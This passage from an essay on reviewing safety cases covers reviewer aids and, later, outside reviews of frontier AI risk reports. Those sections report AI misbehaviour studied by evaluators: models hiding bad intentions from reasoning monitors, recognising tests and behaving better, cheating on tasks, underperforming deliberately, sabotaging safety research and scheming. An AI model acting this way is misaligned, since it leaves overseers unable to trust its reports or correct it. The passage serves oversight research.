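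The usual answer is that a safety case depends on a non-technical judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will kill a patient, but they aren't trained to decide how many deaths are acceptable in return for better pain relief. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "a social and political issue" that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They note that people seem to tolerate deaths on the road more readily than deaths in planes or trains. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the safety regulator to publish an explanation of how it decides which risks are tolerable. Some AI developers face the same question, and Google DeepMind has left society to decide what counts as "severe harm".

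The end of the sheep restrictions shows how the technical and political parts of a decision fit together. For 25 years the government had treated lamb above 1,000 becquerels per kilogram as unsafe. The Food Standards Agency then estimated how much radiation people would receive from eating lamb if it lifted the controls. Even for people who ate a lot of lamb, the highest estimate was 0.21 millisieverts a year, well below the usual reference level of 1. Checking that estimate required specialists, but farmers and consumers had as much right as any physicist to an opinion on whether such a small risk justified the continued disruption to farmers.

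The agency held a 12-week public consultation on its proposal and received 15 responses, most of them supportive. Nisbet reports that a few Welsh farmers worried that shoppers would misunderstand the discussion of risk and stop trusting Welsh lamb. The agency went ahead and received no negative comments from consumers.

This reply gives the public a strong claim to help decide what "safe enough" means, but it doesn't make them better at judging whether a system meets that standard. The two questions are hard to separate. A patient who accepts a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal overdose from a pump hasn't agreed to use one whose true risk is one in a thousand. If volunteers are unrepresentative, that matters even more for a question about values, because no test result can correct their answers.

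Regulators could solve part of this problem by choosing participants instead of waiting for volunteers. In 2014 and 2015 the Environment Agency commissioned a guided dialogue with a sample of the public about how to involve people in reactor assessments. A similar group could discuss which harms from a new system matter most and how much risk is acceptable. But its members would need to hear from a specialist who had looked for flaws in the safety case, because the company's own account might lead them to underestimate the risk.

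## What helps reviewers find more flaws?

A specialist who looks for flaws on the public's behalf will miss some. Researchers have proposed many aids, including lists of typical mistakes, methods of arguing against a safety case, logic-checking software, confidence scores and AI models.

To show that an aid works, researchers would have to give the same safety case to two similar groups of reviewers, one with the aid and one without, then count the flaws each group found. Schroter and colleagues ran this kind of test on training for journal reviewers and found a small, short-lived gain. Designers of safety-case aids have usually tested only whether somebody can use the aid, which is easier to show.

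### Lists of typical mistakes

A reviewer who knows the common ways arguments fail can check each step against them. Greenwell and colleagues wrote their list of 33 fallacies for this purpose. On that list, citing the infusion pump's free-flow alarm would probably count as "using the wrong reasons", because an alarm doesn't stop the drug. Relying on the 300 trial programmings would be a "hasty inductive generalisation", a broad conclusion drawn from too little evidence.

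Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) added six categories to these logical fallacies in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. They derived the categories from six safety arguments, including their own work on small drones. The doubts about the pump below are illustrative.

| Category | A doubt about the pump |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | An alarm does not stop the drug |
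| Context of use | A nurse hangs a bag ten times too strong |
| Validity of the evidence | The nurses in the trial knew that someone was watching them |
| Requirements | The specification limits boluses but not the background flow |
| Structure of the system | One battery powers both the alarm and the valve |
| Deliberate interference | Someone changes the dose limits over the hospital network |
| Uncertainty | The pump has a hazard that nobody has thought of |

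The wrong-bag hazard is harder to find than the table suggests. "Context of use" includes human error, which might prompt a reviewer to ask what a nurse could do wrong apart from mistyping a dose, but the reviewer still has to know that bags come in different strengths. The "uncertainty" row helps even less, because knowing that there may be unknown hazards doesn't identify any of them.

A list can also narrow a reviewer's search. Gohar and colleagues warn that sticking to fixed categories may limit creativity. In the experiment on why cars fail to start, even experienced mechanics mostly overlooked the branches missing from their diagram, which is a good reason to take this warning seriously.

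The group tried its categories on a safety case for a system that authorises drone flights, but left tests with users for later. The study of early-career journal reviewers comes closest to a comparison. They used an online checklist and caught far more of the inadequate items than the usual reviewers did, but also wrongly faulted more of the adequate ones. The two groups also differed in other ways, and the checklist covered exactly the nine items on which the researchers scored them. A checklist probably helps most with the faults it lists and also leads to more false alarms.

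A newer paper, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), reviews 46 papers and proposes a standard form for recording who raised a doubt, what expertise they had, where in the system the doubt applies, why it matters and how the developer dealt with it. A card for the pump might record that a night nurse doubted whether anyone would hear the alarm, and that the manufacturer responded by fitting a second valve. A later reviewer could then check whether that response still holds for the current version. The researchers have filled in cards for two case studies but have not yet tested them with users. The cards could keep developers from forgetting flaws already found, but they are less likely to reveal new ones.

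### Listing doubts and removing them

In an ordinary safety case, the author gives reasons to believe the top-level claim. In eliminative argumentation, the author lists reasons why a claim could be false and tries to remove them one by one. For the claim that free flow will not cause a fatal overdose, the list might begin like this:

- Unless the alarm fails to sound. (The 500 bench tests largely remove this doubt.)
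- Unless nobody hears the alarm. (Open.)
- Unless the nurse arrives after the patient has received a fatal amount. (Open.)
- Unless the nurse clamps the wrong line. (Open.)

Some users of the method score an argument by writing the number of resolved doubts next to the total, which here would be one out of four. The same evidence looked much better in the manufacturer's table, where the alarm had sounded in 500 out of 500 tests. But the score gives trivial and fatal doubts equal weight, and an author can raise it by adding doubts that are easy to resolve.

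Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, say that somebody has to investigate each doubt, even if it starts as vaguely as "I think there is something wrong here". If the doubt is right, the developer must change the system or the argument, or openly accept the problem as an insignificant remaining risk. If the doubt is wrong, the explanation can stay in the safety case for later readers who have the same worry. Until someone has investigated the doubt, the software that supports their method treats the doubted claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported. A single unanswered question about the alarm would therefore stop the manufacturer from completing the safety case.

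A reviewer can also challenge the answer to a doubt. If the manufacturer measured the alarm's volume on an empty ward and concluded that nurses would hear it, the reviewer could object that occupied wards are noisy. Allowing such challenges gives the reviewer a clear place to record the objection and obliges the manufacturer to respond.

Bloomfield and colleagues deliberately leave out how to search for doubts. Their rules ensure that nobody can ignore a doubt about the wrong bag once it is on the list, but somebody still has to think of it first.

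Most of the evidence that the method reveals more flaws comes from practitioners' own accounts. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) asked 19 practitioners which methods they had used. All 19 had used review, 12 defeaters and nine checklists. Only five described checking an argument step by step to see whether each conclusion followed, which they contrasted with checking grammar or notation.

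One participant worked for a company that had written a safety case for each release of its product. When its engineers, who knew the product well, first went looking for doubts, they found about 25 problems they had not seen before, and about 12 were hard to fix. But the company didn't compare looking for doubts with an ordinary review by fresh readers, which might also have found many problems. In Greenwell's separation case, for example, the second reader added 14 fallacies to the first reader's 15 without using this method.

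The idea behind eliminative argumentation, which calls for reasons to doubt every claim, has some experimental support. Nickerson reports that people can give reasons against their own view when someone asks for them.

Participants in Diemert and colleagues' study also described practical difficulties. There is no clear rule for when to stop looking for doubts, and an author can often turn a claim into a doubt, or the reverse, just by rewording it. Some participants worried that readers who didn't know the method would see resolved doubts in the final document as admissions of weakness. Practitioners and researchers also disagree about whether resolving a doubt should make anyone more confident than if nobody had raised it.

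The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and Diemert has published work on eliminative argumentation. Defeaters may therefore be less common in the profession than in this sample (12 out of 19).

### Assurance 2.0 and the counter-case

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) combines the search for doubts with stricter rules for ordinary safety cases. Reasoning steps should be deductive wherever possible, and every list of hazards needs evidence that it is complete. The pump's manufacturer would have to write "These are the only ways the pump could deliver a fatal overdose," which is a specific claim that a reviewer can try to disprove.

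They also want evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure they recommend is

weight = (*p* − *q*) / (*p* + *q*),

where *p* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and *q* is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The weight is close to 1 for strong evidence and 0 for useless evidence, and it is negative for evidence against the claim.

The weight of the keying-error trial depends on the alternative considered. The manufacturer claims that a wrong dose will reach a patient less than once in 100,000 programmings. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the chance of 300 programmings without a wrong dose is 99.7%. If the true rate is one in 100, the chance is about 5%, so the trial's weight against that alternative is about 0.9. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 97%, and the weight is just over 0.01. The trial is therefore strong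 evidence that the rate is lower than one in 100, but almost no evidence that it is as low as the manufacturer claims.

The evidence for the bolus timer is weaker. The pump's programmers have rewritten the timer, and the old version would have passed its 1,000 tests whether or not the new one works. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar example, in which engineers validated a testing tool on the previous version of a system. They conclude that this evidence has no value for requirements that have changed since, unless someone knows more about the tool. In most cases they don't recommend calculating the weight of evidence. They think a reviewer can learn a lot by asking the question and answering "low", "medium" or "high".

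The counter-case is the most ambitious part of the method. For the pump, its author would try to show that a fatal overdose is possible. A natural starting point is the formula for how much drug reaches the patient:

amount of drug = flow rate × time × concentration.

The manufacturer's three hazards all concern how much fluid the pump delivers and how fast, but not the fluid's concentration. Someone who builds a counter-case from this formula has to ask what could make the concentration wrong, and may think of the wrong bag being used even without being a pharmacist. A pharmacist would still be better at judging how often that mistake happens. The formula also leaves out the patient, who may be unusually frail or already sedated by another drug.

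No one appears to have tested whether reviewers who write counter-cases find more flaws than reviewers who don't. The most impressive result for this general approach still comes from a team that applied Leveson's method to a missile defence system without a comparison group. Reviewers have since applied Assurance 2.0 to an AI developer's safety case, which is evidence that people can use it on a new kind of system.

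### Checking the logic by computer

If an author writes a safety argument in symbols, a computer can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed 20 papers that proposed this or something similar. None provided substantial evidence of a benefit, or even that safety arguments often contain the errors such a check would catch.

A computer can detect formal fallacies, which are faults in an argument's structure that remain visible if meaningless symbols replace all the words. For example, an argument that uses its own conclusion as a premise is faulty whatever it is about. An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean. In Graydon's example, a computer "proves" that a company called Desert Bank is next to a river, because banks are next to rivers.

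The pump's safety case could easily contain the same mistake:

1. The pump always delivers the correct dose.
2. A patient who receives the correct dose does not receive a fatal overdose.
3. Therefore the pump never delivers a fatal overdose.

A proof checker would accept this argument. But "dose" in line 1 means a volume of fluid, which the pump measures, and "dose" in line 2 means an amount of drug. With the wrong bag, the pump can deliver the correct volume and still kill the patient.

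The free-flow alarm would pass as well if someone had entered the rule "if the alarm sounds, the patient is safe". The computer can't check whether the rule is true. Writing the rule out might still help, because a human reader is more likely to question a stated rule than one only implied by a line in a diagram.

Graydon compared these limits with the faults that Greenwell's two readers had found in real safety cases. None of the seven kinds of fault was strictly a formal fallacy. The evidence comes from only three safety cases, whose authors may have been unusually careful about form, but it suggests that a logic checker would have missed most of what the readers caught.

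Rushby hoped that automatic checking would save human reviewers' time for questions that need judgement. He also suggested that reviewers could remove an assumption and see whether the proof still worked. A reviewer of the pump could delete "every bag has the labelled strength" and see the proof fail, as long as the author had included that assumption. Graydon credits Rushby as the only author in the survey to say openly that the benefits were a hypothesis that needed testing.

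Fewer people can read a safety argument written in formal notation. A nurse who could have questioned a sentence about alarms may also be unable to follow a page of symbols. If enough people can't read the argument, the system could end up less safe even though the computer finds some errors.

Graydon proposed experiments in which one group of volunteers would look for both formal and informal fallacies, while another would look only for informal ones and leave the formal ones to a computer. Researchers would compare the time each group took and count the formal fallacies that human readers missed. They would also test how well managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors understood the symbolic version of the argument.

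Checking an argument is different from checking the system it describes. Researchers exposed the overdose gap in a real painkiller pump by running its specification on a computer, without a formal safety argument.

### Scoring confidence

Some researchers want to replace a reviewer's overall impression with a number. The reviewer rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a score for the top-level claim. The simplest formula is a weighted average. Other methods use Bayesian networks, which link probabilities, or Dempster–Shafer theory, which uses separate numbers for support for a claim, evidence against it, and uncertainty.

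*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 such techniques. Graydon and Holloway changed a few details in the examples that the techniques' inventors had published, then checked whether the new results made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the 12. The other three had no suitable published example.

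One example has 21 hazards. The ratings below run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the strongest support.

| Version of the safety case | Support from the evidence on hazard 20 | Support for the top-level claim |
|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, all with reasonable evidence | 0.80 | 0.801 |
| The same, but with very bad evidence on hazard 20 | 0.05 | 0.765 |
| The same system and evidence, with hazards 1 to 19 described as one hazard | 0.05 | 0.079 |

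Suppose hazard 20 is the wrong bag. When the evidence on it collapses, the score barely falls, because the good evidence on the other hazards hides the problem. Yet this one hazard can kill a patient even if the other 20 are well controlled. The score then drops by about 90% when somebody describes the other hazards differently, although the system is as dangerous as before.

Using another method, Graydon and Holloway lowered a reviewer's confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%. The calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. A reviewer who was almost certain that the pump's manufacturer had overlooked a hazard would still report a reassuring number.

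A third method uses questions about the people who compiled the hazard list, such as whether records exist of their competence and workshop attendance. Graydon and Holloway imagined two hopelessly incompetent engineers whose incompetence was thoroughly documented. The method could still rate their work very highly, because its questions cover only whether the information exists.

One of these methods could give a few odd results and still be accurate on most safety cases, but somebody would have to show that. Graydon and Holloway found only two empirical studies among the 15 papers they reviewed, and neither counted flaws. In one, 31 master's students judged short pieces of argument. Their judgements typically differed from the formula's results by about one step on a five-point scale, roughly as much as they differed from their own earlier judgements. The researchers used the same students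 to set up the formula and to test it, which may have made it look more accurate than it is. In the other study, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about a method, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate.

Practitioners are mostly sceptical of numerical methods too. Of the 19 people Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of them and only two had used one on a real system. The interviewees generally preferred qualitative methods. One objection was that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who trust calculations in the rest of engineering may trust this one as well. Participants also didn't know what to do with the result, such as whether a rise in score from 0.82 to 0.87 would make a system safe enough to use.

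Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial safety case with around 500 elements, and the methods they describe need two or more numbers for each. A reviewer might have to choose or check over 1,000 numbers, many of them guesses. That time might be better spent on other checks, such as asking a nurse about alarms.

The one clear supporter among the 19 had found that experts respond usefully when asked to correct a provisional figure. Bloomfield and Rushby, who usually advise against putting numbers on evidence, also think it can be enlightening to vary the numbers in a model and see what changes. A score can suggest which evidence deserves a closer look, but it is much less useful as a verdict.

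### AI models as reviewers

A language model can read a safety case in seconds, without the boredom that can affect human reviewers. Researchers began testing models as reviewers when the models were much weaker than today's, so the results are partly out of date.

*CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, a model from the first generation of ChatGPT, on two safety cases for which human analysts had already listed 123 defeaters. One case was for the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, from its own beams, and the other was for a small drone's battery. The researchers gave the model one claim at a time, with no information about the system, and asked it to act as an expert safety analyst and find every defeater.

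The model fully matched more than half of the human analysts' defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested five plausible new defeaters for the drone, including that it might use extra power dodging birds, which sometimes attack drones.

This is a good result for such an old model, but the model also produced repetitive and far-fetched suggestions, such as problems with the budget, and the researchers didn't report how many. A reviewer who has to read 100 suggestions to find five good ones may stop reading. The researchers also didn't test whether analysts found more defeaters with the model than without it.

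The defeaters that the model missed tended to question a hidden assumption. The strength of the drug in the pump's bag is one such assumption. None of the claims in the pump's safety case mentions it, so a model that saw one claim at a time would have had little reason to mention it either. A current model with the whole safety case and general knowledge of hospitals might well mention it.

In *LLMs as Judges*, published in November 2025, Yu and colleagues had four models review whole safety cases written in GSN. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now several generations old. They reviewed four published cases, including one for a patient-controlled painkiller pump. Each model reviewed each case five times for every combination of four criteria and three styles of instruction, which produced 960 reviews.

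DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the pump's safety case included a claim that "overinfusion", or delivering too much fluid, had been dealt with, but gave no argument or evidence for it. Gemini 2.0 Flash noticed this too, but wrongly reported the same flaw for underinfusion. The two claims had the same label, which seems to have caused the error. The correct finding was fairly easy to make, since GSN has a symbol for claims that have not yet been developed, and this one had been left undeveloped. None of the models reliably found all such claims.

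The researchers had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they couldn't calculate what share the models found. Instead, one team member rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was. Detailed instructions greatly improved the ratings. Without them, the models tended to give vague advice that would have fitted almost any safety case.

The models also scored each safety case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average scores were similar, mostly around 3, but their scores for individual cases barely agreed. Agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A developer who wanted a good score could have tried several models and picked the most favorable result.

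Graydon and Lehman (2025), who work at NASA, are much more sceptical in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They presented this survey of 14 works, including the experiment with GPT-3.5, in May 2025, so it covers only models available by then. Eight of the works tested whether the models were effective, and Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had shown that they were.

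Some researchers had tested models on the rules of GSN, but the answers are in manuals available online. Others had asked models to reproduce defeaters from published papers, which the models might have seen in training. The examples were also small academic ones that omitted much of what certifying a real aircraft involves. Graydon and Lehman expected models to struggle with unusual cases because models repeat patterns from their training. That prediction has held up less well than the criticism of the experiments, which applies however capable the model is.

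A test from August 2026 is closer to the judgement a regulator has to make. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that humans would agree 77% of the time.

A model that guessed would match about 46 of the 92 pairs, and would usually score between 37 and 55. The best model scored 60%, or about 55 pairs, which is at the edge of what guessing could produce. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026 and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two of them scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, a score slightly below chance may be due to luck, but the newer models had clearly not closed the gap with humans on this test.

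A model that is bad at choosing the better of two proposals could still produce a useful list of doubts about one, because a human can discard the bad suggestions. The current evidence therefore supports using a model to suggest defeaters more than it supports letting the model decide whether to accept a safety case. Running several models may add less than it seems to, since the AI reviewers in Kim's study raised many of the same points as one another.

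Even good suggestions may not help reviewers. In Recchia's experiment, questions written by GPT-4 made no detectable difference to how well lay readers checked its answers. A specialist might make better use of a stronger model's suggestions, but that would need testing.

Graydon and Lehman point out that a fair test compares whole arrangements of people and tools, and that a cheap alternative may work as well. If models have absorbed common patterns of defeaters, an organisation could give its reviewers a checklist of those patterns instead. Researchers could test this by planting flaws such as the wrong bag in a safety case and giving it to three groups of reviewers, one with no aid, one with a checklist and one with a current AI model. They would need to count false alarms and hours spent as well as flaws found. They should also record which flaws the reviewers found without help, because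 people who expect a model to find the problems may not look as hard.

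## What have outside reviews of frontier AI safety arguments found?

Since 2025, outsiders have published reviews of several real safety arguments about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time).

Most of these reviews come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. It has reviewed risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, using material that Anthropic doesn't show the public. A risk report is a company's written argument about how much risk its models pose, so it serves much the same purpose as a safety case. Another team reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind using little more than the published paper. Neither project was an experiment, but comparing them gives some idea of what reviewers gain and give up when they get access to a company.

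### An answer that did not hold up

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, which serve goals the developers did not intend. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. It considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model quietly spoiling safety research. Three general claims about Claude Opus 4 supported the conclusion on every route: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

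According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the report's unredacted text, sample data from its tests for misalignment, and internal evidence about how well Opus 4 could work on its own. Anthropic also filled in an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on.

One assumption concerned the reasoning that Claude models write before they answer, which Anthropic can read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out instead of giving them up, which would make innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good intentions. Anthropic first said this training pressure had been negligible. Readers of the public version could not have found this mistake, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated,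 found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

The mistake is also a reason for caution about the rest of the checklist. METR asked for more detail on five topics, and the original answer on one of them did not hold up. Nobody knows whether the answers it accepted would have held up to the same questioning. METR wanted to check them by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account broadly matched the company's. METR acknowledged that it had taken many claims on trust and that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review.

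METR agreed that the risk was very low and that each of the nine routes contributed little to it. Its main objection was that the claim about hidden reasoning covered only complex tasks. Keeping quiet about a bad goal or recognising a test might be simple enough for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual, so METR thought Anthropic was too confident about what its tests had ruled out. METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged that sabotage through two of the routes would take complex actions.

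Some of METR's smaller objections required no special access. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's weakness against "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, as a sign that it was unreliable at complex tasks. METR replied that how easily a model can be tricked is barely any evidence of how capable it is. As with the infusion pump's alarm tests, the evidence was accurate but didn't support the claim. Anthropic also reported that its auditors had caught misbehaviour that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. METR pointed out that this misbehaviour was common and easy to trigger, so catching it was weak evidence that the auditors would catch something subtle.

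Anthropic published an internal review by two of its researchers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, alongside METR's. The overlap between these reviews can't be used to estimate how many flaws both missed, although such a capture-recapture estimate was possible for Greenwell's airspace case. Anthropic sent METR a draft of the internal review shortly after METR began work, so METR might have found a shared objection independently or read it in the draft.

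### Two reviews of the case for Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next report covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again called the risk very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, the reviewers saw a draft of another internal review and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of the report, and they asked more than two dozen questions.

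METR agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with the argument on two major points. It doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to find misaligned goals, partly because the model might recognise artificial test scenarios. It also knew of bad behaviour that those tests had missed. On METR's own tasks, for example, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it had checked the two models differently. One of the report's four main claims was that Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, and METR recorded its view of that claim as "uncertain".

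METR's other major disagreement was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought improved tools could turn the model into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found in another Anthropic document that three of the 16 had at first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them again, and METR worried that they might have felt pressure to do so.

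METR dropped three minor objections after Anthropic privately supplied facts that were missing from the report. In one case, METR told readers only that it had learned why the model's behaviour had changed, so the public has to trust METR's judgment that the explanation was good.

Anthropic's private answers could also lower METR's confidence. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at finishing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The company then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments.

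A reviewer who returns to the same company can notice when a new report omits something from an earlier one. The 2025 report had said that its argument held only if no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. The new report left this condition out, and METR asked Anthropic to put it back.

METR returned to the staff survey in a separate review that May. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns a different danger, that AI could take over research and development and speed it up so much that catastrophe becomes more likely. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated this risk very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the models, so the survey was now the main evidence. This time Anthropic showed METR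 the survey questions, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research, and an internal review.

The survey's most serious fault was that the lowest probability employees could select was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic would have reported a unanimous result. Anthropic had also told the employees that the survey was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR had found in its own trials with programmers that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work.

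The second look at the survey also exposed a mistake in METR's first review. In March, METR had written that all five employees who initially gave worrying answers changed them. While preparing the later review, it learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wrote in the summary of its original May review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR had repeated the error because it relied on Anthropic's account of the follow-up.

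A broader objection was that Anthropic had argued only against full automation. AI could speed up research enormously while people still made some of the decisions. Suppose choosing what to investigate takes a tenth of the time on a 100-day project, and AI does everything else ten times faster. The project then takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, so research is about five times as fast even though AI has not fully replaced the researchers. METR gave a similar example without the numbers. Reviewers didn't need confidential data to notice this gap, which resembles the missing hazard in the infusion pump's safety case.

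METR also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that automated AI research would become dangerous before automated research in fields such as biology. It did not investigate this itself, because it lacked expertise in those fields.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. Its confidence came from its own tests and from months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research.

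METR said in March that it would be less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A company doesn't have that evidence when it decides whether to release a new model. If an informed reviewer needs it to feel confident, the written argument was too weak to support the release by itself.

### What Anthropic changed

METR sorted its objections by how much they affected the conclusion. A "significant" issue created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the conclusion, and a "minor" one was very unlikely to matter. METR rated no issue "critical", its most serious category, in these three reviews.

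| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
| Time from start to publication | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Significant issues before and after revision | 6, then 3 | 8, then 6 | 5, then 4 |
| Minor issues before and after revision | 17, then 9 | 15, then 9 | 4, then 3 |
| METR's view of the main conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but not on the report's evidence |

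The reports differed in length and subject, so these counts can't show whether the reports got better or worse over time. The 2025 totals also understate how much Anthropic fixed, since some of the final issues were not in METR's earlier draft. The second figure for May assumes changes that METR expected Anthropic to make.

In May, Anthropic was expected to make two small changes. It would say that one employee had never answered the question, and it would add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools in the survey. Neither change would fix the survey itself. Anthropic's March revisions went further and satisfied METR's request for a clearer account of which abilities a model would need for sabotage. But METR's doubts about the tests for misaligned goals remained. Producing new evidence may take months of experiments, compared with days to correct a sentence.

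Publishing two versions of a review, as METR did in March and May, lets readers see which criticisms the developer acted on. Someone who read only Anthropic's revised report and METR's revised review would think too highly of the argument Anthropic had originally considered good enough. When METR (2026) announced the March review, it promised a further update if Anthropic's public revision contained anything that materially affected its opinion.

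METR may have agreed with all three conclusions because the risks were very low, or because its methods would miss evidence that they weren't. Anthropic could veto publication of the March and May reviews, and a veto can discourage harsh criticism even if nobody uses it. METR reported no changes to its conclusions in any of the three reviews, though in March it reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. In the May review, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which suggests that it was willing to offend the company.

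### Reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case from the outside

In April 2026 Stephen Barrett and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed an argument Google DeepMind had published the year before about Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Scheming" here means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend, and an "inability" case argues that a model couldn't do serious damage that way even if it had such goals.

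The argument runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a reviewer has to challenge the premises or the meaning of the terms. Barrett and colleagues did both. The conclusion was unclear because Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant use inside Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included the software, memory and tools that would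 surround it in use.

The written paper mostly discussed harm through scheming and called the model "almost certainly incapable" of it. The top-level claim in the diagram was that the model "could not" cause severe harm, with no mention of scheming. Google DeepMind had apparently chosen the broader claim deliberately, assuming that human oversight would prevent severe harm whatever its cause.

The first premise assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers' strongest objection was to this assumption. Barrett and colleagues pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. People with access to an important system had made a mistake without hiding anything,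 and the usual controls failed to stop it.

The outage example contradicts the assumption as Google DeepMind wrote it only if we accept the reviewers' definition of severe harm. In other work, Google DeepMind had described severe harms as events that "significantly harm humanity", and a costly computer outage may fall short of that. The reviewers' other example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls below their own $1 billion threshold. The reviewers were right to insist on a definition, because without one neither side can tell whether an example counts as severe harm.

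Barrett and colleagues also checked Google DeepMind's evidence. The company labelled the support for its assumption about oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI models to employees. The company also cited two works as expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness. The reviewers read both and thought they showed at most that such awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety. A lay reader could have looked for the missing examples, but would have found it harder to judge the cited research.

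Barrett and colleagues argued that either stealth or awareness alone might be enough for severe harm, which would greatly weaken the case. They therefore wanted Google DeepMind to establish that the model lacks both abilities, not just one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the evidence makes it 80% likely that the model lacks stealth and 80% likely that it lacks awareness, and that the two are independent. The chance that it lacks at least one is 1 − (0.2 × 0.2), or 96%. But if either ability is enough for severe harm, the model is safe only if it lacks both, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

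For each of the two abilities tested, Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for a narrow claim about how the model performed on the tests, but only weak support for the broad claim that it lacked the ability in real use. They declined to publish numerical scores because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise a useful discipline, but said the results were "not directly useful".

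The team then wrote three counter-cases:

- **The tests can't carry the conclusion.** They covered a narrow range of tasks, and Google DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.
- **Human oversight is a weak foundation.** The paper didn't specify who would check what, and AI systems work faster than people and produce more than people can realistically review.
- **Testing the product isn't enough.** Other safety-critical industries also require evidence about the development process and the organisation.

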